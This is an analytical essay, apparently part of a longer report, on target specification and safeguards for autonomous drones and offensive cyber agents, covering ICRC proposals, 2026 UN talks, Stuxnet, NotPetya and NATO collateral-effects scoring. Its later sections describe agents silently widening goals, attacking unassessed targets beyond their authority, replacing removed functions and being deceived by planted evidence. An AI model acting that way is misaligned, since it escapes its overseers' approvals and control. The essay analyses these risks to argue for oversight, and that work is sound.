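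Expected civilian presence is the hardest part to give to a machine because it is a belief about the world rather than a setting. The staff can turn some of it into conditions for cancelling the attack. If they expect an empty valley and the drone counts sixty vehicles, their expectation was wrong, and the drone should cancel the attack even if it is confident that one of the vehicles is a tank.

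The ICRC wants a treaty to require several of these limits, on target type, duration, scale, area and the presence of civilians. It also wants the treaty to require human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon or, where necessary, make it destroy itself. According to the ICRC, militaries already observe many of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. A drone that searches for and attacks tanks across a populated valley would go well beyond usual practice, and the ICRC worries that militaries are moving in that direction.

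### Why a good recogniser can be wrong most of the time

The area chosen also affects how far a commander can trust the weapon to recognise targets. Suppose an area holds 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them tanks, and the drone's software examines each vehicle once. It recognises 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles as tanks. These rates are invented for the example.

The software flags about 47 of the 50 tanks. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 other vehicles, or about 100. Only about 32% of the flagged vehicles are tanks, so if the drone attacked every vehicle it flagged, about two in three strikes would hit something other than a tank.

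Now suppose the same drone searches an area with 200 vehicles, 40 of them tanks. It flags 38 tanks and one or two of the 160 other vehicles, so about 96% of its flags are right. The software is the same, but it has far fewer chances to mistake another vehicle for a tank.

The software is 95 times as likely to flag a tank as to flag another vehicle, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a tank by 95. In the first area, there is one tank for every 199 other vehicles, so a flag raises the odds from 1:199 to 95:199, a probability of about 32%. In the second, there is one tank for every four other vehicles, so a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 95:4, a probability of about 96%.

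For its flags to be as reliable in the first area as in the second, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one vehicle in 5,000 instead of one in 100. Engineers may take years to achieve that, but a commander may get the same benefit by choosing a different valley. Raising the threshold for a match also makes the flags more reliable, but the drone then misses more tanks. If a stricter setting found only 70% of tanks but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other vehicles, about 78% of the flags in the first area would be right, and the drone would overlook 15 tanks.

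This sum assumes that:

- the staff know roughly how many vehicles and tanks are in the area;
- the error rates from testing hold in the field, and are the same for every vehicle of a kind;
- the software examines each vehicle only once;
- every tank is a lawful target.

The third assumption matters for a drone that circles. If it passed over the first area ten times and could make a fresh mistake on each pass, it would flag about 950 of the other vehicles, and only about 5% of the flagged vehicles would be tanks. In practice, the software would often misidentify a given truck on every pass or on none, so it would wrongly flag fewer vehicles, but a longer search still gives it more chances to make a mistake.

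Deception and unfamiliar conditions attack the second assumption. The next table shows how much.

| Situation | Tanks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vehicles, 50 tanks | 47 | 100 | 32% |
| The same area, but fog raises wrong flags to 5% | 47 | 498 | 9% |
| The same area, but camouflage hides all but 40% of tanks | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 200 vehicles, 40 tanks | 38 | 2 | 96% |
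| The same area, plus 40 decoys that look like tanks | 38 | 40 | 49% |

Decoys mainly waste ammunition, unless the enemy puts them near civilians. Fog and camouflage are worse for civilians, because more of the vehicles the drone flags as targets are then ordinary ones. The ICRC also warns of hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, which it says are more prevalent in war than in peacetime. Weapons will therefore tend to perform better in tests on a quiet range than in war.

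Striking a wrongly flagged vehicle is not always unlawful, because some of the 100 other vehicles may be army trucks, which are also lawful targets. The law of war sets no minimum percentage of correct strikes, but a commander who expected two in three strikes to hit something other than the intended kind of target could hardly claim to have directed the attack at that kind of target, unless nearly every vehicle in the area was military.

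### What test and battlefield figures would have to show

A single accuracy figure is nearly useless to a commander. In the area with 10,000 vehicles, software that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate, because 99.5% of the vehicles are not tanks. A useful test report would give separate rates for missed targets and wrong flags, and describe the weather, terrain, camera height and angle, other vehicles present, and any attempts at deception.

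According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the profile fits the legal definition of a target, how accurately the sensor detects the features, how reliably the software acts on them, and how precisely the weapon strikes. The 95% and 1% in the example measure only how well the sensor and the software perform.

News reports from current wars give little sense of these rates, and neither report cited here gives an error rate. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza that people still control remotely. A hit by such a weapon depends on both the software and the operator, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a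 few instances, but not widely.

### Should a profile ever represent people?

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, it proposed prohibiting any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording would still seem to allow an attack on a tank with its crew inside, because the profile represents the vehicle.

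Its main reason is that people's legal status can change quickly. An attacker may not target soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A target profile describing a person with a rifle could also match a soldier walking out to surrender or a farmer guarding his animals. Recognizing rifles more accurately would not solve this, because carrying a rifle does not establish that someone is a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that the technology cannot understand "contextual signals" in the way a human does.

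Limits on area and time also help less when the targets are soldiers than when they are tanks. If a weapon is confined to a stretch of front that every civilian has left, it can't mistake a civilian for a soldier, but it can still kill a soldier who is trying to surrender.

The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread beyond armies. A government's promise that its own soldiers will be careful does not address this risk. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. WGCU describes a hypothetical swarm that someone programs to kill everyone who wears a red sweater or speaks a certain language.

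States that oppose a ban have mostly defended existing law in general instead of arguing specifically for targeting people. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the unofficial transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that the law of war already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that each state should decide how humans control them. The UN transcript of its expert group's closing session records Türkiye saying that human judgment does not require constant direct control over a weapon, and that references to human judgment should not create legal standards beyond existing law. The United States also opposes binding rules, and its directive allows weapons that select people if senior officials approve them.

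Russia is right that it is already illegal to attack a surrendering soldier, but a person who launched the weapon an hour before the surrender could not have seen it and so had no chance to obey the law. Russia's claim about reducing harm deserves more attention. Frightened or angry soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, so a machine could do better without being perfect. But a soldier who sees a white flag can choose to stop, and Russia gave no figures to show that a machine would do better.

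The ICRC says only that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. That is a judgment, and someone may one day design a weapon that recognises surrender reliably. For now, the ICRC's case against profiles of people is considerably stronger than its case for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A commander can often choose a time and place where the status of vehicles is unlikely to change, but a soldier may surrender anywhere and at any time.

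### What the UN talks have agreed

The UN expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements that a future agreement might contain. A draft from December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, but the ICRC noted that the July 2026 draft no longer contained this restriction. The July draft also did not ban weapons that target people. It prohibited the use of weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires, and it called for tests in realistic and variable environments.

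The text was cut further in the final week. An unofficial transcript from the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

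According to the chair's summary of the adopted report in the UN transcript, the elements include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. The summary does not mention a ban on targeting people or a rule limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature.

Whether a weapon fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends partly on how a commander specifies the target. The chair told the United Nations meeting that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves. The US directive draws much the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. A drone sent against six tanks at a known crossroads might therefore fall outside the description, but only if it cannot also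 choose its own tanks from a class, because the chair's test is based on what the weapon can do.

The elements are not a treaty. Türkiye accepted them on the understanding that they create no new obligations and that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has.

The next decision was up to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

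Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise under which states will "elaborate" an instrument within two years, and the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference president said the text avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement remained possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

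The opponents were a minority. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. About 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, according to Khaama Press. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee, according to the ICRC, as reported by Anews.

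The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s when talks on landmines stalled. The United States never ratified the resulting Ottawa Convention, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence states that don't join, though this is less certain because the leading military powers expect to need the technology. In the meantime, the conference's decision does not change what a commander must write in an order.

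## How can a target be specified for an autonomous cyber agent?

A commander who sends software instead of a munition against the airfield's radars has less guidance for writing the order. According to Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), the UN talks had avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the drafters of Directive 3000.09 left out cyber capabilities because time was short and the subject was already complicated. Limits that work for physical weapons are also hard to apply to software. A circle on a map can keep a munition away from a neutral country's radar, but software follows network connections, which cross borders.

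### Why area and appearance are poor guides

NATO CCDCOE's *Cyber Commanders' Handbook* (2020), a guide that NATO's cyber defence centre wrote with officers from several national commands, distinguishes three kinds of location for a computer. A computer's physical location is its place on the map. Its logical location is its position in a network, meaning what it is connected to. The third kind concerns the people and accounts that use the computer, and how closely they are related to the target. A radar's control computer may stand fifty metres from a civilian weather office's computer and have no connection to it, while exchanging data every second with a rented server abroad. For an agent, the foreign server is closer to the radar's computer than the weather office's computer is.

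Disconnecting a computer from the internet does not reliably put it out of a cyber agent's reach. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations (AJP-3.20)* counts even devices that appear unconnected as potential targets. Stuxnet got into the disconnected computers of an Iranian plant, though it needed human help to do so.

A network address is a less reliable way to specify a target than map coordinates, because administrators reassign addresses, sometimes automatically and every day. Several machines can also share one address when seen from outside their network. In a commercial data centre, an army's supply database and a clinic's appointment system may even run on the same physical computer.

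Appearance is less useful for identifying a cyber target than for identifying a tank. A military computer often runs the same operating system and database software as a bank's computer, and the same model of industrial controller may run a radar's cooling system in one place and a bottling line in another. Whether such a machine is a lawful target usually depends on how it is used.

An agent has one advantage over a drone, because it can read the files, user names and settings inside its target. Guarino therefore thought precise targeting should not be difficult for software. Commanders could define the target network by its addresses, or describe the target by its technical characteristics, applications or the type of data it holds.

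This is too optimistic, as Guarino's own description of cyberspace suggests. If an agent sees only a tiny fraction of its surroundings, it may identify a server correctly without learning that a hospital depends on it, because the evidence is on a machine it never enters. Defenders can also plant false evidence. Prescott mentions honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure intruders away from real ones. An agent that trusts what it reads could attack a decoy or reveal its methods there.

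### Three ways to state the target

Suppose the commander wants the airfield's radars off from 4 to 6 a.m. The staff could give the agent a fixed list of systems, a technical description that a system must match, or only the goal.

A fixed list might name fourteen computers, each by its address and a hardware identifier. Lawyers can review each machine, and staff can estimate the civilian harm from attacking it. But the list goes out of date. If technicians replace a broken computer overnight, the agent finds only thirteen targets and a radar may stay on. It is worse if a machine keeps its identity but changes its job. If the army gives an old server to the ambulance service, the list still marks it as a target. The agent must also pass through other machines to reach the fourteen and can do harm on the way, so the order has to state what it may do to those machines.

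A technical description might specify a computer that runs a particular air-defence program, controls a particular model of radar and has the airfield's name in its settings. This description would still match if the computer's address changed or technicians replaced the machine. The staff can test the agent on a cyber range, a closed network built for trials, where it should attack a copy of the radar's controller and leave copies of a waterworks and a civilian radar alone. They cannot test the agent against every system that might match. The radar's manufacturer may have sold the same software to a neutral country, so the airfield's name belongs in the description.

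Each condition added to a target's description makes the agent less likely to match the wrong system, but it also gives the enemy another way to prevent a correct match, deliberately or by accident. For example, NATO CCDCOE warns that the owner may update a system a minute before the attack.

An agent might be given only a goal, such as keeping the radars off between four and six. It then chooses its own targets and can adapt if a computer has moved. Guarino expected that agents able to gather their own intelligence would need far less information at the start than conventional cyber weapons, so there would also be less work to do before launch.

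If a commander gives an agent a goal, such as shutting down a group of radars, nobody has chosen the targets yet, so the commander can check only the wording of the goal and the agent's behaviour in tests. The agent could meet this goal by stopping the radars' control software or by cutting the electricity to the whole district. Adding "without harming civilians" to the goal helps only as far as the agent can tell who depends on the electricity.

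An order can combine these approaches. The goal can guide the agent's route and timing, while a list or description limits what it may damage and another clause limits how it may do so. The commander will not know the agent's exact path, but can check the limits on damage before signing the order.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The Stuxnet program spread widely but did physical damage only to equipment that matched a very narrow description. Its target was a set of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. In its dossier on the program, the American security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Almost none of these computers controlled centrifuges, and the program damaged no machinery on those that did not.

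Part of the description was in the program's data. The Langner Group's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011), by specialists in industrial control systems, treats the data as more striking evidence than the code. For one of Stuxnet's two attack routines, the data pointed to six groups of 31 drives, the devices that set motor speeds. The plant's centrifuges were connected in groups of 164, called cascades. According to The Langner Group, the routine that changed the rotor speeds acted on one cascade, and the routine that controlled valves and pumps acted on six, which would hold 984 centrifuges. Very few other factories would have had the same arrangement.

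Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* found that an early version of Stuxnet extensively checked the configuration of the system it had reached before it began the valve attack. During the attack, it prevented operators from changing the valves. Staff at a plant mistaken for the target would therefore have struggled to undo the error, so the check had to be right.

Stuxnet's check had to be very strict because the program infected so many computers. If the check had wrongly matched one in a thousand of them, Stuxnet would have started its attack in about 100 wrong places. That error rate would be excellent for a recogniser on a drone that sees 200 vehicles, but disastrous in a program that copies itself.

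Larsson (2025) takes a harsher view in *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*, a review of 74 papers, and refers to the considerable civilian impact of Stuxnet's indiscriminate spread. "Indiscriminate" is a fair word for the spread, since owners around the world had to find and remove a program that had nothing to do with them, but it does not fit the physical damage. Larsson also counts harm from the later reuse of a weapon's technology, which no target description can prevent. Once a program has reached thousands of strangers' computers, some of those strangers can take it apart and adapt it.

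NotPetya had no comparable limit. In June 2017 its operators, whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military, released it through an update to an accounting program that many firms used to file taxes in Ukraine. This aimed it roughly at Ukraine, but NotPetya did not check for a particular military or industrial target before doing damage. It copied itself through the networks it reached and made computers' data unreadable, including at multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

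The Danish shipping company Maersk told investors it expected to lose $200 million to $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed to Wired an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. That estimate is rough, because many victims never published their losses, but plausible. Larsson writes that state-sponsored attacks on banks and government bodies frequently cost billions.

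Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread by themselves, so self-copying alone does not explain the difference in damage. Stuxnet applied its strictest limit just before it did damage, whereas NotPetya was limited mainly by where its makers chose to release it. They may not have wanted a tighter limit. Stuxnet's makers also knew one plant in extraordinary detail, and a commander with a week to prepare will rarely know as much about a target.

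NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, lies between the two. One state's armed forces write self-spreading software to reach and permanently damage the consoles of an enemy's command system, and civilians in a country outside the war may also be harmed. The legal question is whether proportionality covers those civilians. Either way, the staff should include them in the estimate, because the software can easily spread to them.

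### Checking a power-control system that serves a hospital

Before an attack, the staff must positively identify the target, which means having enough reliable intelligence to confirm that it is the object they intend to attack. NATO CCDCOE treats whether the target is lawful as a separate question. For example, a system administrator may or may not be a valid target, depending on where they are and what they are doing at the time.

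Suppose a regional electricity company uses one control system to operate the breakers, the large switches that feed an enemy air base and the town's hospital. The commander wants the base without power for an hour. Officers identify the building that houses the controller, its connections and equipment in the network, and the accounts its engineers use. If all three match, they have almost certainly found the right controller. They may still have learned nothing about the hospital, because confirming what a system is, known as positive identification, doesn't show who else depends on it.

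The handbook covers the hospital in a separate collateral effects estimate, with six steps:

1. **Target validation.** The staff confirm positive identification and check that the rules of engagement allow the attack. If either is missing, the process stops. Something on the no-strike list needs approval from a higher authority.
2. **Propagation.** They estimate whether the effect can leave the target and reach connected networks or others further away. If it cannot, the estimate is zero and the process ends.
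3. **Protected objects.** They ask whether the effect could reach something on the no-strike list, such as the hospital.
4. **Persistence.** They ask whether the attacker or the owner could reverse the effect.
5. **Scoring.** They score the expected civilian deaths, the kind of other systems affected and the effort needed to recover.
6. **Recommendation.** They add the three scores and write a short summary for the commander. A total of 3 to 6 is low, 7 to 10 is medium, and 11 or more is high.

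The second step could go badly wrong here, because the handbook defines propagation by how far an effect spreads through networks, but the effect that matters is the loss of electricity, which travels along power lines. If the agent never leaves the controller, a hurried officer might enter zero and stop before reaching the question about the hospital. The staff have to trace everything the controller does in the physical world as well as its network connections.

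The table scores three ways of cutting the base's power. The facts are invented, and the scale is the handbook's.

| | Wipe the controller | Shut it down for an hour | Open only the base's breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths (1, 3 or 5) | 3, because the hospital's generators may run out of fuel | 1, because the generators last long enough | 1, because the hospital keeps its power |
| Other systems affected (1 to 5, or 10) | 10, because the town loses its supply | 10, for the same reason | 5, because the agent touches shared infrastructure without cutting the town's supply |
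| Recovery (1 to 5) | 5, because the company must replace the system | 2, because its own staff can restart it | 1, because the attacker can close the breaker again |
| Total | 18, high | 13, high | 7, medium |

Cutting the town's supply would score at least 12 even if it lasted a minute and killed nobody, because direct harm to the output of critical infrastructure scores 10 on its own. That caution is sensible, but the scale is weaker elsewhere. An attack expected to kill more civilians than the commander may accept scores 5 for deaths, and if the other two scores are 1, the total is only 7, or medium. The commander would still need further authorisation or a way to reduce the deaths, but the total alone would be misleading. The scale also leaves out non-fatal injuries and, as written, has no score for exactly one death.

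A total also does not show whether an attack is proportionate, because it does not measure the military advantage. *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, which draws on interviews with commanders and fieldwork in joint exercises, proposes assessing collateral damage and military advantage together, along with any disadvantage to the attacker's own forces.

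The handbook is expert advice and does not bind NATO or its members. Its editors acknowledge that militaries understand collateral effects in cyberspace much less well than damage from bombs, and cannot quantify them in the same way. Larsson suggests updating national cyber doctrines to require estimates of these effects. He also found that researchers define cyber collateral damage in widely different ways, so a doctrine would first have to define what counts as collateral damage.

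The six steps depend on the staff knowing what the operation will do, which they may not if the agent is autonomous. If the order says only to keep the base without power for an hour, the agent might choose any of the three methods, so the staff should use the score for the worst of them, 18. If the order permits the agent only to operate one named breaker, the score is 7. The estimate is therefore most useful while the staff are still writing the order, when they can use it to decide which of the agent's options to remove.

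### How confident the officers were

Prescott reports a survey of 21 US officers that gives some reason to doubt that people would make these judgements well even if they had the time. Daryl Caudle, a US naval officer, carried out the survey for a dissertation in 2010. The 15 men and six women had served on the staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had 22 years of military service on average, but only a little over one year of experience in making cyber warfare decisions.

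They found it technically hard to tell military objectives from civilian objects. They also worried about causing unintended knock-on effects, which slowed their decisions. They described their rules of engagement as "nascent and generally untested", and thought existing law did not address problems such as cloud computing and cross-border data. They considered the certainty required about an attacker's identity before a response "arbitrary and unrealistically high".

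Caudle's study also discusses mathematical chaos, where small differences at the start can lead to large differences in the result. Prescott explains that, for a commander, this means the same action in very similar circumstances will not always have the same effect. If so, a successful trial on a cyber range is weaker evidence than a successful missile trial, because the real network will never quite match the copy on the range.

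The survey was small, covered officers on one staff and was mostly about responding to attacks rather than releasing agents. It is also sixteen years old, and cyber commands have gained much experience since then. It cannot show how well today's officers would do.

Prescott saw a case for giving more of these decisions to software, because a program does not get tired or frightened and can combine more information than a person can. He also reported the critics' reply that operators may become unwilling to challenge it. His case is stronger for decisions that people make badly when rushed than for the ones these officers found hard. The officers often lacked information about who was using a system and what attacking it would lead to. An agent inside the network may have even less of that information, and it will decide faster.

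### Targets of opportunity

Armed forces have good military reasons to let an agent attack a target of opportunity, such as a fuel depot whose control system it finds on its way to an air-defence headquarters. Finding a weakness in a system and preparing to use it takes a long time, and the owner may repair the weakness at any moment. NATO CCDCOE tells planners not to count on cyber effects at short notice unless someone has prepared and authorised them in advance. An agent already inside the depot's system has an opportunity that the staff might need months to recreate. Pilots and soldiers also attack targets that their orders don't name, which the law allows if they take the required precautions.

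But nobody has assessed the depot using the six steps. It may supply an armoured brigade or heat the town, and the agent may be unable to tell which. An unexpected chain of effects could also turn a minor operation into one serious enough for the enemy to claim a right to use force in self-defence.

Authority is an even bigger obstacle. According to the handbook, each country's political leaders, not the military commander, generally decide whether to use offensive cyber operations. An agent that chose to attack the depot would be making a decision that its own commander may have no power to make.

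The agent may also damage something its own side needs. In a case that Prescott cites, the US Army and the CIA disagreed about whether to take down a website. The CIA and Saudi intelligence used the site to gather information on jihadists, who were using it to plan attacks on army units. An agent searching for enemy websites could have found good evidence that this one was hostile, and no sign that an allied intelligence service was behind it.

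The agent could report the depot and wait for an answer, if it has a link to its base. Prescott discusses speeding up such decisions by having several commanders on duty at once, with the more senior ones deciding on attacks likely to cause more incidental harm. He doubts that this would save enough time against attacks that unfold in fractions of a second, but that matters little for a fuel depot, which will probably still be in place the next day.

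An agent without a link should record what it found and leave the depot alone, unless the staff foresaw such a target. They could have written a technical description of military fuel depots in the area, estimated the collateral effects and allowed one reversible action, such as closing a particular valve. With the necessary approval, the agent could then attack a depot that nobody had known about, but people would already have decided what kind of depot it may attack and what it may do there. This rule would rule out some lawful attacks, but the alternative is to let the agent judge what an unfamiliar system is used for, which is the task it is least equipped to do.

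### Letting the agent revise its goals

Stuxnet failed Guarino's test of autonomy because its targeting criteria were fixed, but this was an advantage for a commander because it limited the damage. An agent that learns needs an order that states what it may change in response to what it learns.

The agent must be free to revise its map of the network, since the staff's map will be incomplete and soon wrong. It can usually have some freedom over methods too, but a new method can involve a new target. For example, an agent told to keep the radars off may learn that their software restarts within minutes, whereas a power cut lasts for hours. It then has a reason to attack the electricity company, even though its goal has not changed. The order should therefore fix the permitted targets and effects separately from the goal, so that success in one attempt cannot widen them in the next.

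The argument for letting an agent revise the goal itself is that good subordinates do the same. If the enemy moves control of the radars to another building, a capable officer understands that the purpose was to protect the aircraft, and adapts. An agent bound to its original wording might keep attacking a headquarters that no longer controls the radars.

A capable officer can be wrong about the commander's purpose too, but other people usually have a chance to notice. When a silent agent replaces its goal, nobody knows that the staff's approvals and estimates no longer apply to what it is doing. Prescott reports that critics ask whether anyone can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning system will learn. In a network, the enemy can influence what it learns. A defender who discovers the agent could feed it false evidence that its goal has moved, perhaps to a neutral country's computers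 or to a system on the agent's own side.

These dangers arise when an agent widens or replaces its goal. They are much smaller when it narrows or abandons the goal, for example because it finds patient records on a computer it expected to be military, or because its time has run out. A defender could exploit this by planting false patient records, but that would stop the attack rather than harm civilians. An agent could therefore be allowed to drop targets by itself but need a new order to add any. It will sometimes stop when a good officer would have continued, and the staff will have to prepare another mission if they still want the radars off.

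## Which safeguards should be built in?

A careful order can still lead to an unintended attack. The staff may have misjudged the target, the software may misapply a sound order, or the enemy may change the situation after launch. A safeguard is a technical or procedural limit meant to prevent, stop or contain such an attack.

The safeguards a system needs depend on the harm it could do if everything went wrong. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO research workshop, describe this risk in terms of impact, the unintended harm a system could cause, and reach, how far away it could cause it. A missile's reach is its range, but a program in a network may reach every connected device. They argue that reach should not exceed what the mission needs. A munition that has to search ten kilometres around an airfield should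 not carry fuel for two hundred, and an agent sent against one controller does not need to be able to copy itself.

### Safeguards from design to review

| Stage | Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Legal review and testing | The weapon is unlawful, or does not behave as specified | The enemy does something the testers never tried |
| Before launch | Authorisation | Someone starts an attack without the authority or the facts | The facts change after the signature |
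| During the mission | Limits on action and spread | The system chooses a harmful method, or reaches something nobody assessed | A permitted action has an unexpected effect |
| During the mission | Monitoring | The system departs from its orders unnoticed | The operator notices too late |
| During the mission | Recall | The order was right at launch but has become wrong | The link fails |
| End | Expiry | The system keeps acting on old information | It stops halfway through an action |
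| End | Self-destruction | A leftover weapon hurts someone, or the enemy reuses it | The mechanism fails |
| Afterwards | Review | The next mission repeats the mistake | The records are missing |

Tests of a single device can miss behaviour that emerges only in groups. In an example from the workshop report, the machines that pass traffic between networks each learn to slow down when one source suddenly sends far more traffic than usual. This is sensible for one machine, but in an emergency all of them may slow down at once, just when people most need the network. Kott and colleagues therefore want testers to test groups as well as single devices, and then to test the groups in a realistic copy of their surroundings. They also suggest running three versions of an agent's software and letting the majority choose the next action. The vote protects against a fault in one version, but not against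 a fault that all three share from training on the same data.

Some systems automate the final authorisation. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes missile defences that can fire by themselves once every subsystem shows green. The same inputs always give the same decision, which makes such a system fast and fairly easy to test. But the system checks only what its designers thought to include. If they forgot a check for airliners, every subsystem could show green for an airliner that had strayed off course, whereas a person might notice that the check was missing.

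Limits on action are most reliable when they do not depend on the software they restrict. The workshop report suggests physically separating lethal equipment from the part of a system that a learning agent controls, so that even a rogue agent could not fire. A commander cannot do this for a cyber agent in an enemy's network, because their own side controls nothing around it, so nearly all of the agent's limits have to be in its own code. Leaving out a dangerous function is therefore safer than including it with a rule against using it, although an agent that can write new code might be able to replace the missing function.

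Kott and colleagues also consider keeping an agent's rules in a sealed part of its software and making the agent destroy itself if anything changes them. This would stop an enemy from secretly rewriting the rules, but it would also let an enemy destroy the agent by making any change to them. It also wouldn't help if the rules were intact but the sensors were wrong. A weapon with a perfect rule against attacking ambulances might still attack one it had mistaken for a truck.

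Reviewing a mission afterwards depends on records, but field equipment often has so little storage that it deletes data before it returns. Self-destruction makes this worse, because it normally erases the agent's logs too. The base should keep an exact copy of the software, the order and the approvals, but these show only what the agent was meant to do. Unless the agent sends reports to the base during the mission, investigators may have to work out what it did from the damage.

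### The communication dilemma

Recall is the most flexible safeguard because a person can use it to respond to something nobody predicted. If refugees enter the valley ten minutes after the drone does, a commander who hears about it can call the drone back, even if nobody wrote a rule about refugees. But recall requires a communications link, which Guarino called "a complex problem" in itself.

An enemy can jam, detect or hijack the link between a weapon and its controllers. Jamming stops the controllers from recalling the weapon. Detection reveals the weapon and possibly the people controlling it. Hijacking is the most dangerous, because an enemy who can send convincing orders can stop the weapon or aim it at someone else.

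The remedies conflict. Frequent contact lets the commander recall a weapon quickly and makes jamming obvious, but it gives the enemy more signals to find. Rare contact is harder to detect, but the commander may learn of a mistake hours late. Authentication, a cryptographic check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, helps against hijacking but not against the other two dangers. A receive-only link is a partial compromise for a munition, which can receive a recall without transmitting, but the commander will not know whether the recall arrived. Such a link helps a cyber agent less, because the people who run the network may see even incoming messages.

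A forged order to attack a new target is more dangerous than a forged order to stop, because it could kill people rather than just end the mission. A system could therefore accept a stop order from any one of several authorised command posts but require two of them to approve a new target. An enemy who stole one post's credentials could then stop the weapon, but for most missions that risk is worth accepting.

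### What to do when the link fails

A system that loses contact can stop, return or continue within narrow limits.

If a system loses contact before its attack has begun, the obvious choice is to stop. This prevents it from acting on an order that its commander may be trying to cancel, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon just by jamming the link. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if an aircraft stops flying and crashes. Suppose a cyber agent shuts down a controller to cut an air base's power for an hour, but the controller also serves a town, and the agent loses contact after thirty minutes. If it halts, the town may stay without power, so the safe course is to carry out only the part of the mission that restores the supply. "Stop" should therefore mean reaching a safe condition, which engineers have to define beforehand for each stage of the mission.

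A drone with enough fuel can return, which lets its owner recover the drone and its records. But an enemy who jams its control link may also jam its navigation or follow it home. Returning makes little sense for a software agent, because retracing its path would touch more computers. The useful equivalent is for the agent to deactivate or delete itself where it is.

Continuing after losing contact preserves the mission, and it may be reasonable if the commander expected silence, for example because the order told a munition to search for forty minutes without contact. A system should have less freedom to act if the silence is unexpected. If it should have received a message every five minutes, it has lost a safeguard its commander relied on when approving the mission. It could keep observing, or finish an attack on a target that a person had already confirmed, but it should not select new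 targets. It should also stop sooner than planned, because nobody can correct its information any more.

The order should state how long the commander expects to be out of contact with the system and what the system must do when that period ends. An offensive agent in a network shared with civilians should normally stop. A munition over an empty stretch of sea can safely continue for longer.

### Expiry, self-destruction and the precedent of mines

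Expiry and self-destruction need no communications link, so they still work when recall does not. Most policies describe such safeguards only in general terms, but the law on landmines sets numerical requirements for them. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which regulates mines used on land and is annexed to the UN convention on conventional weapons, defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that automatically destroys the munition. It defines self-deactivation as making a mine inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out.

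Forces sometimes scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery. The protocol requires manufacturers to design and build these mines so that:

- no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days, counting both self-destruction and the back-up deactivation.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, the standard allows up to 1,000 to fail to destroy themselves in the first 30 days, and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 survive the first 30 days, late self-destruction and the back-up must together disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. If only 200 survived, the back-up could miss 10 of them and the mines would still meet the standard.

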